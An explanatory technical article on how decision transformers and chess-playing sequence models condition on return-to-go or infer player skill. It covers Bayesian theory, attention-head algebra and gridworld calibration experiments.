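# How sequence-model agents use return-to-go and player skill internally

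## Background: models that are told, or infer, how well to play

A sequence-model agent is a neural network that chooses actions by predicting how a sequence continues. It is trained on past episodes of some activity, such as games of chess or runs through a maze, each written out as a sequence. Like a language model, it learns to predict what comes next from the sequence so far. To make it act, a program feeds it a live episode and carries out the action it predicts next.

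Records of play contain both good and bad play, so a network that predicts them well must be able to produce both. Which it produces depends on a signal about how good the play should be. In a decision transformer, the best-known design of this kind, the user supplies this signal as a number called the return-to-go. A network trained on chess moves alone gets no such number and can only infer the players' strength from their moves. Interpretability researchers have studied how networks represent these signals, how the signals reach the point where the network selects an action, and what they change there. Most of the detailed work was done in 2023 and 2024 on very small networks.

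### Imitation by prediction

The simplest form of the method is behaviour cloning, which trains a network to give high probability to whatever the recorded player did in each situation, then lets it act. The network copies strong and weak players alike. Suppose strong players supply a quarter of the episodes and always turn left at one junction, while everybody else turns right. A clone that sees only the junction will match these frequencies and turn left a quarter of the time, so it will play worse than the strong players.

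The clone could better predict the turn at the junction if it also had the episode's earlier moves or its final score. If strong players also moved differently earlier in the episode, those moves are evidence about who is playing. Labeling every recorded episode with its final score would teach the clone that players turn left in high-scoring episodes, so a user who asks for a high score would get left turns.

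### The decision transformer

*Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2021) attached the score to the episodes its model trained on. It proposed this design as an alternative to the usual algorithms for offline reinforcement learning, which means learning to act well from a fixed set of recorded episodes with no further practice. Many of those algorithms learn a value function, an estimate of future reward, and correct the estimate at each step using the estimate at the next. The decision transformer has no value function and is trained only on the prediction task. It was broadly competitive with those algorithms on the benchmarks of 2021.

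The return-to-go at step $t$ is the sum of the rewards from that step to the end of the episode:

$$\hat R_t = \sum_{t'=t}^{T} r_{t'}$$

Each time step becomes three tokens, the return-to-go $\hat R_t$, the state $s_t$ and the action $a_t$, in that order. An episode is the sequence of these triples from step 1 to step $T$.

The return-to-go can be calculated only after an episode ends. Training uses finished episodes, so a program can add up the rewards backwards from the last step. At run time, the user instead picks a number, called the commanded return, and enters it as the first return-to-go. After each action, the program subtracts the reward just received and writes the remainder into the next return token.

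For example, a recorded episode might have three steps with rewards 1, 0 and 2. In a live episode, the user might command a return of 3 and the agent might collect 0, 2 and 0.

| Step | Recorded reward | Return token in training | Live reward | Return token at run time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 + 0 + 2 = 3 | 0 | 3 (the command) |
| 2 | 0 | 0 + 2 = 2 | 2 | 3 − 0 = 3 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 3 − 2 = 1 |

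The live episode's achieved return is 2, one less than the commanded return. This mismatch can never happen in training, where each return token equals the total reward that came next, so the last return token always equals the last reward. A user chooses the commanded return before the episode is played, and the environment may not allow the agent to reach it. The agent can also exceed the command. If the user had commanded 1 and the agent had then collected 2, the next return token would have been −1, a value that may not appear in any training episode.

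The surrounding program, not the network, does the subtraction. The network receives the last $K$ time steps as $3K$ tokens, with one token each for the return, state and action at every step. Separate linear layers embed the three kinds of input (a convolutional network embeds image states instead), and all three tokens of a step share a learned vector that marks the time. The network predicts $a_t$ at the position of the state token $s_t$, where it has access to $\hat R_t$, $s_t$ and everything earlier in the window, but a mask hides $a_t$. Training raises the probability of the recorded action, or lowers the squared error if actions are continuous. The loss gives no extra weight to high returns, so a poorly played episode with a low label is as good a training example as a well-played one.

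The target return can also come from the model's own predictions. In a toy problem, Chen and colleagues trained a network on 1,000 random walks of ten steps over a graph with 20 nodes. Each step before reaching the goal had a reward of −1, so the return-to-go was minus the number of steps left. They chose the return token by multiplying the network's predicted probability for each possible return-to-go by the tenth power of a prior that favoured short paths. The generated paths were close to the shortest possible. Most already appeared within a training walk, but 15.8% combined pieces of suboptimal walks, which is called "stitching". Stitching is harder in other settings, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, lists difficulty with it as the central limitation of the decision transformer.

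### Inside the transformer

The vocabulary for the network's parts comes largely from Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. A token enters as an embedding, a vector that in small models has up to a few hundred entries. For a character of text the embedding is an entry in a lookup table. The return-to-go is a single number, so the linear layer turns it into that number times a learned vector, plus a constant vector, and raising the return moves the return token along a straight line. (The 2021 design then applies layer normalisation, which rescales each vector to a standard size, or for Atari games a tanh function, which flattens out for large inputs. Either one bends the line.)

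The embedding is the initial value of the residual stream, the running vector at each token position. Every layer reads from this vector and adds its output to it. The final vector is therefore the sum of the embedding and all the layer outputs, so a researcher can ask how much each term contributed.

Attention heads move information between positions, and they are the only components that do. For the token at position $i$, a head computes a weight $A_{ij}$ for every position $j$ that the mask lets it see, with the weights adding up to 1, and then adds to the stream at $i$

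$$\sum_j A_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j ,$$

where $x_j$ is the residual stream at position $j$. The weights come from a softmax over the scores $x_i^{\top} W_Q^{\top} W_K\, x_j$. (A softmax turns a list of scores into positive numbers that sum to 1.) The matrices fall into two pairs. $W_Q$ and $W_K$ make up the QK circuit, which determines where the head attends; $W_O$ and $W_V$ make up the OV circuit, which determines what the head writes once it attends there. McCormick (2025) finds it clearer to think of the attention weights as coming in after the output matrix, as in the sum above, although working code applies them earlier. The result is the same.

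After the attention heads of a layer comes an MLP layer, a small feed-forward network that processes each position separately. It multiplies the vector at that position by one matrix, applies a nonlinear function and multiplies the result by another matrix. Elhage and colleagues left MLP layers out of most of their analysis and reported much less success in understanding them. This gap matters when reading a study that explains a model's heads in detail but its MLP layers in only a sentence.

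The model's final matrix turns the residual stream into logits, one score per possible action or character, and a softmax turns the logits into probabilities. Only the differences between logits affect the probabilities, so logits of 2, 1 and 0 give the same probabilities as logits of 7, 6 and 5, about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Joseph Bloom (2023), in *Decision Transformer Interpretability*, therefore measured how much each component changed the difference between two actions' logits, such as forward minus right. The direction in the residual stream that increases this difference is called a preference direction.

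Bloom also pointed out a constraint that makes decision transformers convenient to study. The action prediction comes from the state token, the commanded return sits on a different token, and so the return can affect the action only if an attention head carries something across. Consider the smallest case, a context of one time step, where the state token can attend to the return token or to itself. If the head puts weight $\alpha$ on the return token, it writes

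$$\alpha\, W_O W_V\, x_R + (1-\alpha)\, W_O W_V\, x_s .$$

The size of the return can affect the head's output through $x_R$, by changing how much the head passes on. It can also affect $\alpha$, the weight on the return token, because the attention score depends on $x_R$. In a one-layer network without layer normalisation, that score is a linear function of the return for any given state, so $\alpha$ follows an S-shaped curve, $1/(1+e^{-(cR+d)})$, with $c$ and $d$ depending on the state. For example, with $c = 8$ and $d = -4$, $\alpha$ is 0.02 at a return of 0, 0.5 at 0.5 and 0.98 at 1. Even a single head can therefore respond to a smoothly varying return almost like a switch. Whether trained networks do this has to be tested empirically.

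A few techniques recur throughout the literature. Ablation replaces a component's output with zero, or with its average over many inputs, to see which behaviour disappears. Activation patching copies an activation from one run into another that differs in one respect, such as the commanded return, and measures how far the second run's behaviour shifts toward the first's. A linear probe is a linear classifier trained to predict a quantity, such as a player's strength, from the model's activations. If it succeeds, the activations contain information about the quantity, but the model may not use that information. Steering adds a chosen vector to the activations while the model runs, such as the average activation in strong play minus the average in weak play, and checks whether behaviour shifts as expected.

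### MiniGrid

The gridworld studies use MiniGrid, a library of small two-dimensional environments described in *Minigrid & Miniworld* (Chevalier-Boisvert, Dai and colleagues, 2023). Each environment is a grid of tiles, and each tile is empty or holds one object, such as a wall, a key or a goal. The agent has seven actions: turn left, turn right, move forward, pick up, drop, toggle (which opens doors, for example) and done. Many of these do nothing in most situations, and experimenters often remove some. The agents in *Lifelong Reinforcement Learning with Modulating Masks* (2022), for example, can only turn left, turn right and move forward, because their tasks only involve navigation.

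The agent usually sees only part of the grid. In Farama Foundation's *Source code for minigrid.wrappers*, the standard image is a 7 by 7 by 3 array. It covers a square of 49 tiles and uses three whole numbers per tile to give the object's type, colour and state (for instance, whether a door is open or locked). Each observation therefore has 147 numbers, few enough for a researcher to trace the effect of a single tile. Because its view is limited, the agent may need to remember something it can no longer see.

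Reward is sparse. By default the agent gets nothing until it completes the task, and *Avoidance Learning Using Observational Reinforcement Learning* (2019) gives the usual formula for what it gets then:

$$1 - 0.9 \times \frac{\text{steps taken}}{\text{maximum steps}}$$

Under this reward scheme, with a limit of 100 steps, an agent that reaches the goal on step 20 receives 0.82. All earlier rewards are zero, so every return token in the decision transformer's input for that episode is 0.82, and the run-time subtraction changes nothing until the episode ends. A user who commands 0.82 is in effect asking the agent to reach the goal exactly on step 20. No episode can match a command between 0 and 0.1, because failure gives 0 and the slowest success gives 0.1. The studies vary the reward scheme, sometimes adding penalties, but gaps in the possible returns are typical of gridworlds.

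### Chess transcripts and the Elo scale

A chess transcript lists the moves of a game in order, as in "1.e4 e5 2.Qh5 Nc6 3.Bc4 Nf6 4.Qxf7#". A character-level model receives this as a string of characters and predicts each one from those before it, so a move like Nf3 takes three predictions. The model receives no picture of the board, no list of legal moves and, unless the transcript includes them, no player ratings. But the moves are evidence of each player's strength, which may differ between the two. In the game above, Black's third move overlooks a mate in one, a mistake few experienced players would make, so a good predictor should expect more such mistakes from Black.

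The common measure of strength is the Elo rating. It defines the expected score of player $i$ against player $j$, counting a win as 1 and a draw as one half, by

$$E = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(R_i - R_j)/400}} .$$

For a lead of 200 points, the power of ten is $10^{-0.5}$, or about 0.32, and the expected score is 1/1.32, or 0.76. Ben-Moshe and Genesove (2026) stress in *Technology Shocks, Relative Performance Measures, and Outcomes* that the expected score depends only on the rating difference, so a 2400 player against a 2200 player has the same 0.76 as an 1800 player against a 1600 player. A lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one (*Aggregating Elo Ratings*, 2026), or an expected score of 0.91. The official table of the international chess federation, FIDE (2023), also gives 0.76 for a lead of 200 points but gives 0.92 for 400, so the values used in practice differ slightly from the formula.

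After a game, a player's rating changes by $K(S - E)$, where $S$ is the actual score and $K$ scales the change. This $K$ is unrelated to the context length of a decision transformer. With $K = 20$, the favourite in the 200-point example gains about 5 points for a win and loses about 15 for a defeat.

Ratings are relative, so the same rating can mean different levels of play at different times. Ben-Moshe and Genesove compared 3.9 million tournament games from before and after the pandemic interruption of 2020–21, during which free chess engines also improved greatly. Ratings hardly changed, but draws, which are more common among strong players, became more frequent. By that measure, a player rated 2000 after the interruption resembled one rated 2144 before it. The study used only game results, not moves, so its evidence for better play is indirect. Still, it matters for any network trained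 on rated games, because the network can learn only how players rated 2000 played in one pool over one period.

### Supplied and inferred signals

A return-to-go or a rating given as an input is a supplied signal. It sits at a known position in the sequence, and the experimenter knows its value and can change it without changing the rest of the input. Work on supplied signals can therefore begin with a sweep over commanded values. Player skill in a bare transcript is an inferred quantity. No token contains it, so if the network represents skill, it has to estimate it from the moves and revise the estimate as the game goes on. An experimenter who changes the moves to change the apparent skill also changes the board position, so work on inferred skill usually begins with a probe to find the estimate and then tries steering to alter it.

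The two also fail in different ways. A supplied signal can contradict the rest of the sequence, as when a user asks for master-level play for a player who has just given away a queen. An inferred estimate is based on that same history and is more likely to be vague, especially after only two or three moves that players of every level make.

Return and skill are different quantities, although Chen and colleagues describe choosing a return as choosing the policy's expertise. Return-to-go is the total reward still to come in an episode, so it changes as rewards come in, while a player's skill stays roughly constant through a game. For example, a grandmaster in a lost position has high skill but a low expected return.

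Many systems mix the two arrangements. Later variants of the decision transformer condition on information other than return, and *DT-JEPA* (2026) lists several. Generalized DT uses future states and other statistics of the trajectory. Prompt-DT puts demonstrations of the task before the sequence, and the network must infer the task from these. A network can also infer the return. In one experiment, Chen and colleagues withheld the first return token and trained the network to predict returns on a task where the agent must pick up a key in one room to open a door two rooms later. The predicted chance of success changed during the episode in response to events such as picking up the key.

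Even an ordinary decision transformer, which is given a return-to-go, may also partly infer how well to play. Chen and colleagues cut the context on Atari games to a single time step, although each state still included several recent frames. On a scale where 100 is a professional player, the score fell from 106 to 2.5 on Pong and from 268 to 74 on Breakout. They suggested that a longer history lets the network identify which of the many recorded policies produced the actions. That would be the same general kind of skill inference as in chess. But the cut removed past states and returns as well as past actions, so the drop in scores doesn't show which of them the network relied on.

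## Theory: what conditioning on return or skill should do

A network that predicts recorded play has a best possible output for every input that occurs in its training data. That output depends only on the data, so it can serve as a baseline for trained models. A model may behave oddly because it accurately predicts unusual patterns in the data.

### Reweighting by return

With unlimited data, the prediction loss is lowest when the network outputs the frequency with which the recorded players took each action $a$, among the cases where they were in state $s$ and went on to collect return $R$. Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, write this frequency using Bayes' rule:

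$$P(a \mid s, R) = P(a \mid s)\,\frac{P(R \mid s, a)}{P(R \mid s)}$$

The state $s$ includes any history in the network's window. The first factor is plain behaviour cloning. The fraction raises the probability of actions that led to $R$ more often than average and lowers the probability of the rest. Its denominator is the same for every action, so $P(a \mid s, R)$ is proportional to $P(a \mid s)\,P(R \mid s, a)$. For returns on a continuous scale, *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the same formula with probability densities.

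Suppose the recorded players turned left at a junction 20% of the time and right 80% of the time. Left turns led to a return of 1 in 90% of cases and right turns in 5%, and the return was otherwise 0. To condition on a return, a perfect predictor weights each turn by its frequency times the probability that it led to that return. For a command of 1, the weights are 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 for left and 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04 for right, so the predictor turns left with probability 0.18/0.22, or 82%. For a command of 0, the weights are 0.02 and 0.76, so it turns left 3% of the time.

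A command of 0.5 has no right answer, because no recorded episode had that return. Both weights are zero, so the formula gives 0/0. The training loss contains no term for such a token, but the network still outputs something when a user enters one. If its log-odds (the difference between the two logits) change linearly between the two recorded returns, left becomes the likelier turn at about 0.71. A network that switches at 0.1 or 0.9 fits the data equally well. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) makes this point about commands far above any recorded return, but it also applies to gaps between recorded returns. The data for Joseph Bloom's first gridworld model had such a gap between −1 and 0, and he argued against judging the model on commands in that range.

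Behaviour can also switch sharply where there is plenty of data. Suppose both turns are equally common and their returns follow bell curves with means $\mu_L$ and $\mu_R$ and the same standard deviation $\sigma$. The log-odds of turning left are then

$$\frac{\mu_L - \mu_R}{\sigma^2}\left(R - \frac{\mu_L + \mu_R}{2}\right).$$

With mean returns of 0.7 and 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.1, the probability of turning left rises from 12% at a commanded return of 0.45 to 88% at 0.55. If the standard deviation is 0.3, it rises only from 44% to 56%. A sudden change in behaviour is therefore weak evidence that a network contains a discrete switch, because a perfect predictor would change just as suddenly when returns are well separated.

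### Why a perfect predictor still makes mistakes

At the junction, a perfect predictor with a command of 1 still turns right 18% of the time, because some of the recorded players succeeded after turning right. It collects the return of 1 in 75% of episodes. The recorded players managed 22%, and always turning left would give 90%. (A program that always takes the most probable action, instead of sampling, would get the 90%.)

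In *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, Russo (2026) calculates the size of this improvement when episodes either succeed or fail. He defines the action-influence at a state as the variance of the success probability across the recorded players' actions, divided by the square of its mean. He proves that it equals the relative improvement in success rate from conditioning one decision on success. At the junction it is 0.1156/0.0484, or 2.39, which matches the 239% gain from 22% to 75%. In Russo's own example, two equally common actions succeed with probabilities 0.495 and 0.505. Conditioning on success raises the success rate from 0.5 to only 0.50005, one hundredth of the gain from always choosing the better action.

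Russo also proves that exact conditioning on success never lowers the success rate, and that when it fails to help, it hardly changes the policy. The proof requires a perfect predictor and a success criterion that matches the real objective, so the guarantee does not extend to a decision transformer trained on limited data and conditioned on one particular return.

Part of the shortfall comes from the term $P(R \mid s, a)$, which describes what happened when the *recorded players* chose the later actions. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a three-round game in which an agent plays a diamond or a heart each round. Three diamonds always win, a heart in the first round wins half the time whatever follows, and every other sequence loses. Players who choose at random win a quarter of the time after opening with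 a diamond and half the time after opening with a heart, so a perfect predictor of their play, conditioned on winning, opens with a diamond only a third of the time. It would always win after opening with a diamond, because it would then play two more, but its first move is based on how often the random players won after each opening.

Retraining the model on its own games helps because the later moves in those games are better, whereas more data from the same players would not help. In this game, one round of retraining raises the probability of an opening diamond from 1/3 to 1/2, and a second raises it to 2/3. Douglas and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges on optimal play. They also trained decision transformers on simple games to demonstrate both the failure and how retraining fixes it.

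### When commanding a high return works

Brandfonbrener and colleagues give conditions under which a perfect predictor achieves roughly what the user commands. Recorded play must reach the commanded return with probability at least $\alpha_f$ from every starting state. (This is a property of the data, unrelated to the attention weight $\alpha$.) The environment must be nearly deterministic, meaning that at each step the next state or reward differs from its usual value with probability at most $\varepsilon$. The program must also subtract each reward from the command, as decision transformers do. For episodes of $H$ steps with rewards between 0 and 1, the average achieved return then falls short of the command by at most

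$$\varepsilon\left(\frac{1}{\alpha_f} + 2\right)H^2 .$$

In a deterministic environment, $\varepsilon$ is zero and so is the shortfall. If the user also knows the best possible return, and it occurs in the data, commanding it gives optimal play. This holds even when starting positions are random. With slight randomness in the environment, however, the guarantee weakens quickly as episodes get longer. With $\varepsilon = 0.001$ and $\alpha_f = 0.1$, the bound on the shortfall is 1.2 for a ten-step episode, whose maximum return is 10. For 100 steps the bound is 120, which exceeds the maximum return of 100 and so guarantees nothing.

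Conditioning on return can still lose a lot of reward in a slightly random environment if good play is rare in the data. In one of their examples, a good action succeeds 99% of the time, but the recorded players chose it only 1% of the time. The rest of the time they chose an action that succeeds 1% of the time. Successes after the two actions are therefore equally common in the data, so an agent given a command of 1 (success) picks each action half the time and succeeds 50% of the time. The only other return in the data is 0, so no other command would do better.

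Štrupl, Szehr and colleagues (2025), in *On the Convergence and Stability of Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning*, seem more optimistic. They study algorithms that repeatedly collect episodes and retrain on them, and treat the decision transformer as roughly one iteration of this process. They show that, in finite environments and without errors from limited data, these methods come close to optimal behaviour when the environment is close enough to deterministic. The two results are compatible because, in the example above, making the environment less random also makes the good action rarer in the data, so $\varepsilon/\alpha_f$ never becomes small. The ratio would become small if the recorded players' behaviour stayed fixed. Štrupl and colleagues also illustrate a random environment where a tiny change in the transition probabilities appears to cause a jump in how often the agent reaches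 its goal.

Limited data is a problem for return conditioning even in deterministic environments. Brandfonbrener and colleagues construct one in which the better of two opening actions leads to a place where the agent can earn 1 per step, but the recorded players took the rewarding action there only a tenth of the time. The worse opening leads to a place where the agent can earn 0.5 per step, and the players took the rewarding action there half the time. Most returns possible on both routes are therefore more common on the worse one. Only returns above $H/2$ point to the better opening, and they occur in at most one episode in $10^{H/2}$. When $H$ is 20 steps, that is one in ten billion. Algorithms that learn a value function only need enough examples of each individual step, because they can combine steps from different episodes. These algorithms have their own weaknesses, and *Free from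 Bellman Completeness* (2023) gives theoretical reasons why return conditioning can outperform them in deterministic environments with enough data.

Joining steps from different episodes is the stitching problem again. Suppose one recorded episode earns 5 before a doorway and 2 after it, while another earns 2 before the same doorway and 4 after it. The first episode's start and the second's ending would together earn 9, but no recorded episode had a return of 9. If the command is 7, the agent repeats the first episode. It earns 5 on the way to the doorway, the program subtracts that from the command, and the agent then chooses the ending that earns the remaining 2 instead of the one that earns 4.

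Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *How to Provably Improve Return Conditioned Supervised Learning?*, drop the subtraction. Their method instead commands, at each state, the highest return that recorded play could achieve from there. At the doorway this return is 4, and the agent collects 9. For deterministic environments, they estimate this return by looking up the best one recorded from that state. They prove that the ideal version of the method does at least as well as any command that follows the subtraction rule. The case for the method is clearest in deterministic environments, because elsewhere the highest recorded return may have been luck.

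### Luck that looks like skill

*You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) describes a gambling task with three actions, each of which the recorded players chose a third of the time. One action always pays 1. Another pays 1 half the time but loses enough otherwise to average −2.5. This gamble produced a third of the episodes that paid 1. A model that predicts the recorded actions perfectly therefore gambles a third of the time when conditioned on a return of 1, and its average return is 2/3 × 1 − 1/3 × 2.5, or about −0.17. More data cannot correct this, because the model already matches how often each action was taken in the episodes that paid 1.

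The error comes from selecting episodes by an outcome that the player did not fully control. The gamble always wins in the episodes that returned 1, but no policy could make it always win in the real environment. Paster and colleagues prove that a perfect predictor can reliably achieve a goal only if knowing that an episode met the goal does not make the environment's behavior in that episode any easier to predict. The final return usually does not meet this condition in a random environment.

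Their remedy, called ESPER, replaces each episode's return with an average. One network sorts episodes into clusters that help predict the player's actions, and an adversarial loss penalises it if the clusters also help a second network predict the environment's next state. Each episode's label is then based on the average return of its cluster, so a lucky gamble gets the same poor label as an unlucky one. On three tasks where the best possible average is 1, they compared it with an ordinary decision transformer and with CQL, a method that learns a value function:

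| Task | Decision transformer | CQL | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Connect Four against a random-style opponent | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| The puzzle game 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

These are averages over three training runs. The gambling result is close to what Bayes' rule predicts, so at least in that task, the flaw comes from what the model is conditioned on, not from poor training.

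Very high targets make the problem worse. Russo considers 100 slot-machine arms with payoffs between 0 and 1. One arm averages 0.9 and varies little, while the other 99 average 0.5 and tend to pay close to 0 or close to 1. If "success" means a payoff above 0.8, the good arm succeeds about 92% of the time and a typical volatile arm about 30%. If it means a payoff above 0.99, the figures are about 1.5% and 6%, so conditioning on success favours the volatile arms. Raising the commanded return to improve play can therefore make it riskier.

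Luck affects results in chess too, although its rules involve no chance. For each player, the opponent's blunders are luck, and the transcript of a win may contain poor moves that the opponent failed to punish. The result of a game is therefore a noisier label for the quality of its moves than the player's rating, which is based on many games.

### The formula for inferred skill

When no token gives the player's strength, the best prediction is an average over the possible skill levels. Write $m$ for the next move, $h$ for the game so far and $k$ for a skill level:

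$$P(m \mid h) = \sum_k P(m \mid h, k)\,P(k \mid h)$$

The last factor is the posterior, the probability of each skill level given the moves so far. A level's posterior probability is proportional to its frequency in the data times the probability that a player at that level would make all those moves. The average is called the posterior predictive distribution. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (2021) applies the same idea to language models, with hidden "concepts" in place of skill levels.

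A few poor moves can change the prediction quickly. Suppose half the players are strong and half weak, and that in a typical position a strong player makes a poor move 5% of the time and a weak player 20%, so each poor move multiplies the odds that the player is weak by four. Suppose also that in the next position a strong player would find the best move 80% of the time and a weak player 30%.

| Poor moves so far | Probability that the player is strong | Predicted probability of the best move |
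|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.06 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 0.02 | 0.31 |

The odds that a player is strong rise more slowly after a sound move than they fall after a poor one. A strong player makes a sound move with probability 0.95 and a weak player with probability 0.80, so each sound move multiplies the odds by only 1.19, and it takes about eight sound moves to cancel one poor move.

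A network could approximate these predictions without computing the two factors separately. It could also use only the most probable skill level instead of averaging over all of them. *In-Context Learning Dynamics with Random Binary Sequences* (2023) draws this contrast for language models. After one poor move in the table, averaging gives the best move a probability of 0.40, while using only the most probable level gives 0.30. The best evidence for a separate skill estimate comes from Chess-GPT, a transformer trained on chess transcripts. *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (2024) proposes that Chess-GPT computes the board state and a range of plausible moves in parallel with a skill estimate, which then influences the choice of move in the final layers. That would match the formula closely, but it is a hypothesis based on where probes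 succeed.

When the model plays, some of the moves in $h$ are its own. *Shaking the foundations* (2021) warns that the Bayesian account of prediction does not generally carry over to a model that generates its own actions. Douglas and colleagues give the example of a stock trader with private information. A model that learned from the trader's actions alone has to guess whether to buy or sell, but it predicts a profit either way because the trader always made one. The effect is milder for skill. If the model samples exactly from the mixture above, one poor move in the first position lowers the probability of a strong player from 0.50 to 0.20, while a sound move raises it to 0.54. Poor moves are rare enough that the average probability stays at 0.50. Over many games, the model would play like players drawn at random from the data, strong in some games and weak in others.

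Lowering the temperature, which makes sampling favour the most likely moves more strongly, breaks this balance. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) prove that an equal-weight average of several players cannot outperform the best of them if the program samples from it directly. At a low temperature, sampling works like a majority vote, which can beat every individual if their mistakes differ. They trained chess transformers on games by players rated up to 1000, 1300 or 1500. At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on the two weaker groups reached ratings of about 1500, but the model trained on players up to 1500 did not surpass the players in its data. The proof does not cover the posterior weighting in the skill formula, but the experiment shows that changing the temperature can make the same network play much better, so comparisons of models' strength need to hold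 temperature fixed.

### What a single attention head can do with a return

Bayes' rule determines the ideal output on the training data, but the architecture influences the output on other inputs. For the simplest decision transformer, we can derive the possible outputs there with a little algebra, though we haven't measured them in a trained network. The derivation assumes a linear return embedding, no layer normalisation and a window that holds only a return token and a state token, as in Bloom's one-layer model.

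The return token is $x_R = Ru + b$, where $u$ is a learned vector and $b$ collects everything that does not depend on the return. From the state token $x_s$, the head's attention score for the return token is $x_s^\top W_Q^\top W_K (Ru + b)$, and its score for the state token itself is $x_s^\top W_Q^\top W_K x_s$. The difference between the two scores is $cR + d$, which gives the S-shaped curve described earlier, the logistic function $\alpha = 1/(1 + e^{-(cR + d)})$, with

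$$c = x_s^\top W_Q^\top W_K u, \qquad d = x_s^\top W_Q^\top W_K (b - x_s)$$

The usual scaling of attention scores changes only the size of $c$ and $d$. Both depend on the state, so the same head can respond steeply to the return when an obstacle is ahead and hardly at all in an empty corridor.

The head's effect on a preference direction, such as left over right, is

$$\alpha\,(gR + q) + (1 - \alpha)\,v ,$$

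where $g$, $q$ and $v$ are what the OV circuit contributes to that direction from $u$, $b$ and $x_s$. Take $c = 8$ and $d = -4$, as in the earlier example, with $g = 2$, $q = 0$ and $v = -1$:

| Commanded return | Attention to the return token | Effect on left over right |
|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.00 | −1.00 |
| 0 | 0.02 | −0.98 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0.98 | 1.95 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 6.00 |

If $c$ is positive, the attention weight shrinks exponentially for very negative returns, much faster than the return token grows, so the head's output settles at a constant. For large positive returns, nearly all the attention is on the return token, and the output grows in proportion to the return. If $c$ is negative, these two behaviors swap. If $c$ is zero, the attention stays fixed and the output is linear in the return. An extreme command can therefore leave the action probabilities almost unchanged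 or push one action close to certainty, and either may happen even if no recorded episode supports it.

Layer normalisation removes the unlimited growth because it fixes the vector's size after subtracting the mean of its entries. For very large $R$, the normalised return token approaches a fixed vector in the direction of $u$, and for very negative $R$ it approaches the opposite vector. Attention and output therefore level off, and the attention weight need not end near 0 or 1. Large commands become hard to tell apart. If $u$ and $b$ are perpendicular and equally long after the mean is removed, the normalised vector lies 45 degrees from $b$ at a return of 1, 84 degrees at 10 and 89 degrees at 100. Without $b$, every positive return would give the same vector, so the token would carry only the sign of the command.

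A tanh has a similar effect but works differently. It acts on each entry of the return token separately, and different entries can flatten out at different returns. The token therefore traces a curve that bends in several places before reaching a fixed limit, and a single head's attention can rise and then fall as the commanded return increases. The original models of Chen and colleagues had one or the other, so the straight-line extrapolation of the simple case does not apply to them.

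Larger models complicate the derivation in other ways. With several time steps in the window, the softmax covers many tokens, and changing the initial command shifts all the return tokens together. If the command is extreme enough, attention goes to the token whose score rises fastest. In a second layer, the state token may already contain information about the return, which makes attention scores curved functions of $R$ even without normalisation.

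## Gridworld tests: where behaviour switches as the commanded return changes

The simplest test of a decision transformer is to run it many times with different commanded returns and record what it does. Joseph Bloom did this in February 2023 with a one-layer model for a MiniGrid task with moving obstacles, and in May with a three-layer model for a task that needs memory. Both models could succeed or fail on command, but neither learned to succeed at a chosen speed.

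### Dynamic Obstacles

In the Dynamic Obstacles task, the agent has to reach a green goal square while balls move around the grid at random. The grid size and goal position are fixed, and the agent can only turn left, turn right or move forward. Bloom writes that walking into a ball or a wall ends the episode with a reward of −1, though the library's documentation, Farama Foundation's *Dynamic Obstacles*, mentions this penalty only for obstacles. Reaching the goal earns a positive reward that shrinks with time, and running out of time earns 0.

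Bloom trained an agent on the task with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard trial-and-error learning algorithm, and stored the episodes it produced during training. They range from crashes to quick successes. He used training episodes because storing them was quicker than sampling agents of varying quality, which would have been ideal. Unfinished episodes stopped at 300 steps with a reward of 0, except for a few that a quirk of the data collection cut short. Far more episodes had a return near 0.8 than near 0.3.

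Early versions of the decision transformer avoided the goal as well as the obstacles, and Bloom fixed this by training more often on the final steps of the recorded episodes. In a final step, the agent typically enters the goal, hits something or runs out of time. Repeating the first two kinds of step makes moving forward more common in the training data at those positions. A network that fits the altered data will therefore enter the goal when the commanded return is high, or hit a ball when it is −1, more readily than the recorded agent did in episodes with those returns. This may explain some of the sharpness in the model's behaviour.

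Bloom tried models with up to two layers and with windows of one, three or nine time steps. He chose the model that most reliably did well when commanded to get a high return. It had one layer, two attention heads and a one-step window. This network has no record of past moves, so it cannot use them to infer which stage of the PPO agent's training to imitate. It receives a vector for the current time step, which gives a small clue because a skilled agent would rarely still be playing at step 250. Otherwise, the command is its main information about how well to play.

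### The calibration curve

A calibration curve plots the average achieved return against the commanded return, so a perfectly calibrated model would give a diagonal line. Bloom ran 500 episodes at each command. The documentation for his code, *src.decision_transformer package*, lists 21 default commands, from −1 to 1 in steps of 0.1.

The curve was S-shaped. It met the diagonal at −1, at 0 and near 1, and departed from it in between. Bloom acknowledged that the model appeared highly miscalibrated but thought it good enough to analyse, because it played in the right way at each of the three points. At −1 it reliably failed, at 0 it usually survived until time ran out, and at high commands it reliably reached the goal. He summarised the differences as follows, using 0.90 as the high command because the time penalty makes a return of 1 impossible:

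| Behaviour | Command −1 | Command 0 | Command 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoids walls | yes | yes | yes |
| Avoids obstacles | no | yes | yes |
| Avoids the goal | yes | yes | no |

Between −1 and 0 the model starts to avoid obstacles, and between 0 and 0.90 it stops avoiding the goal.

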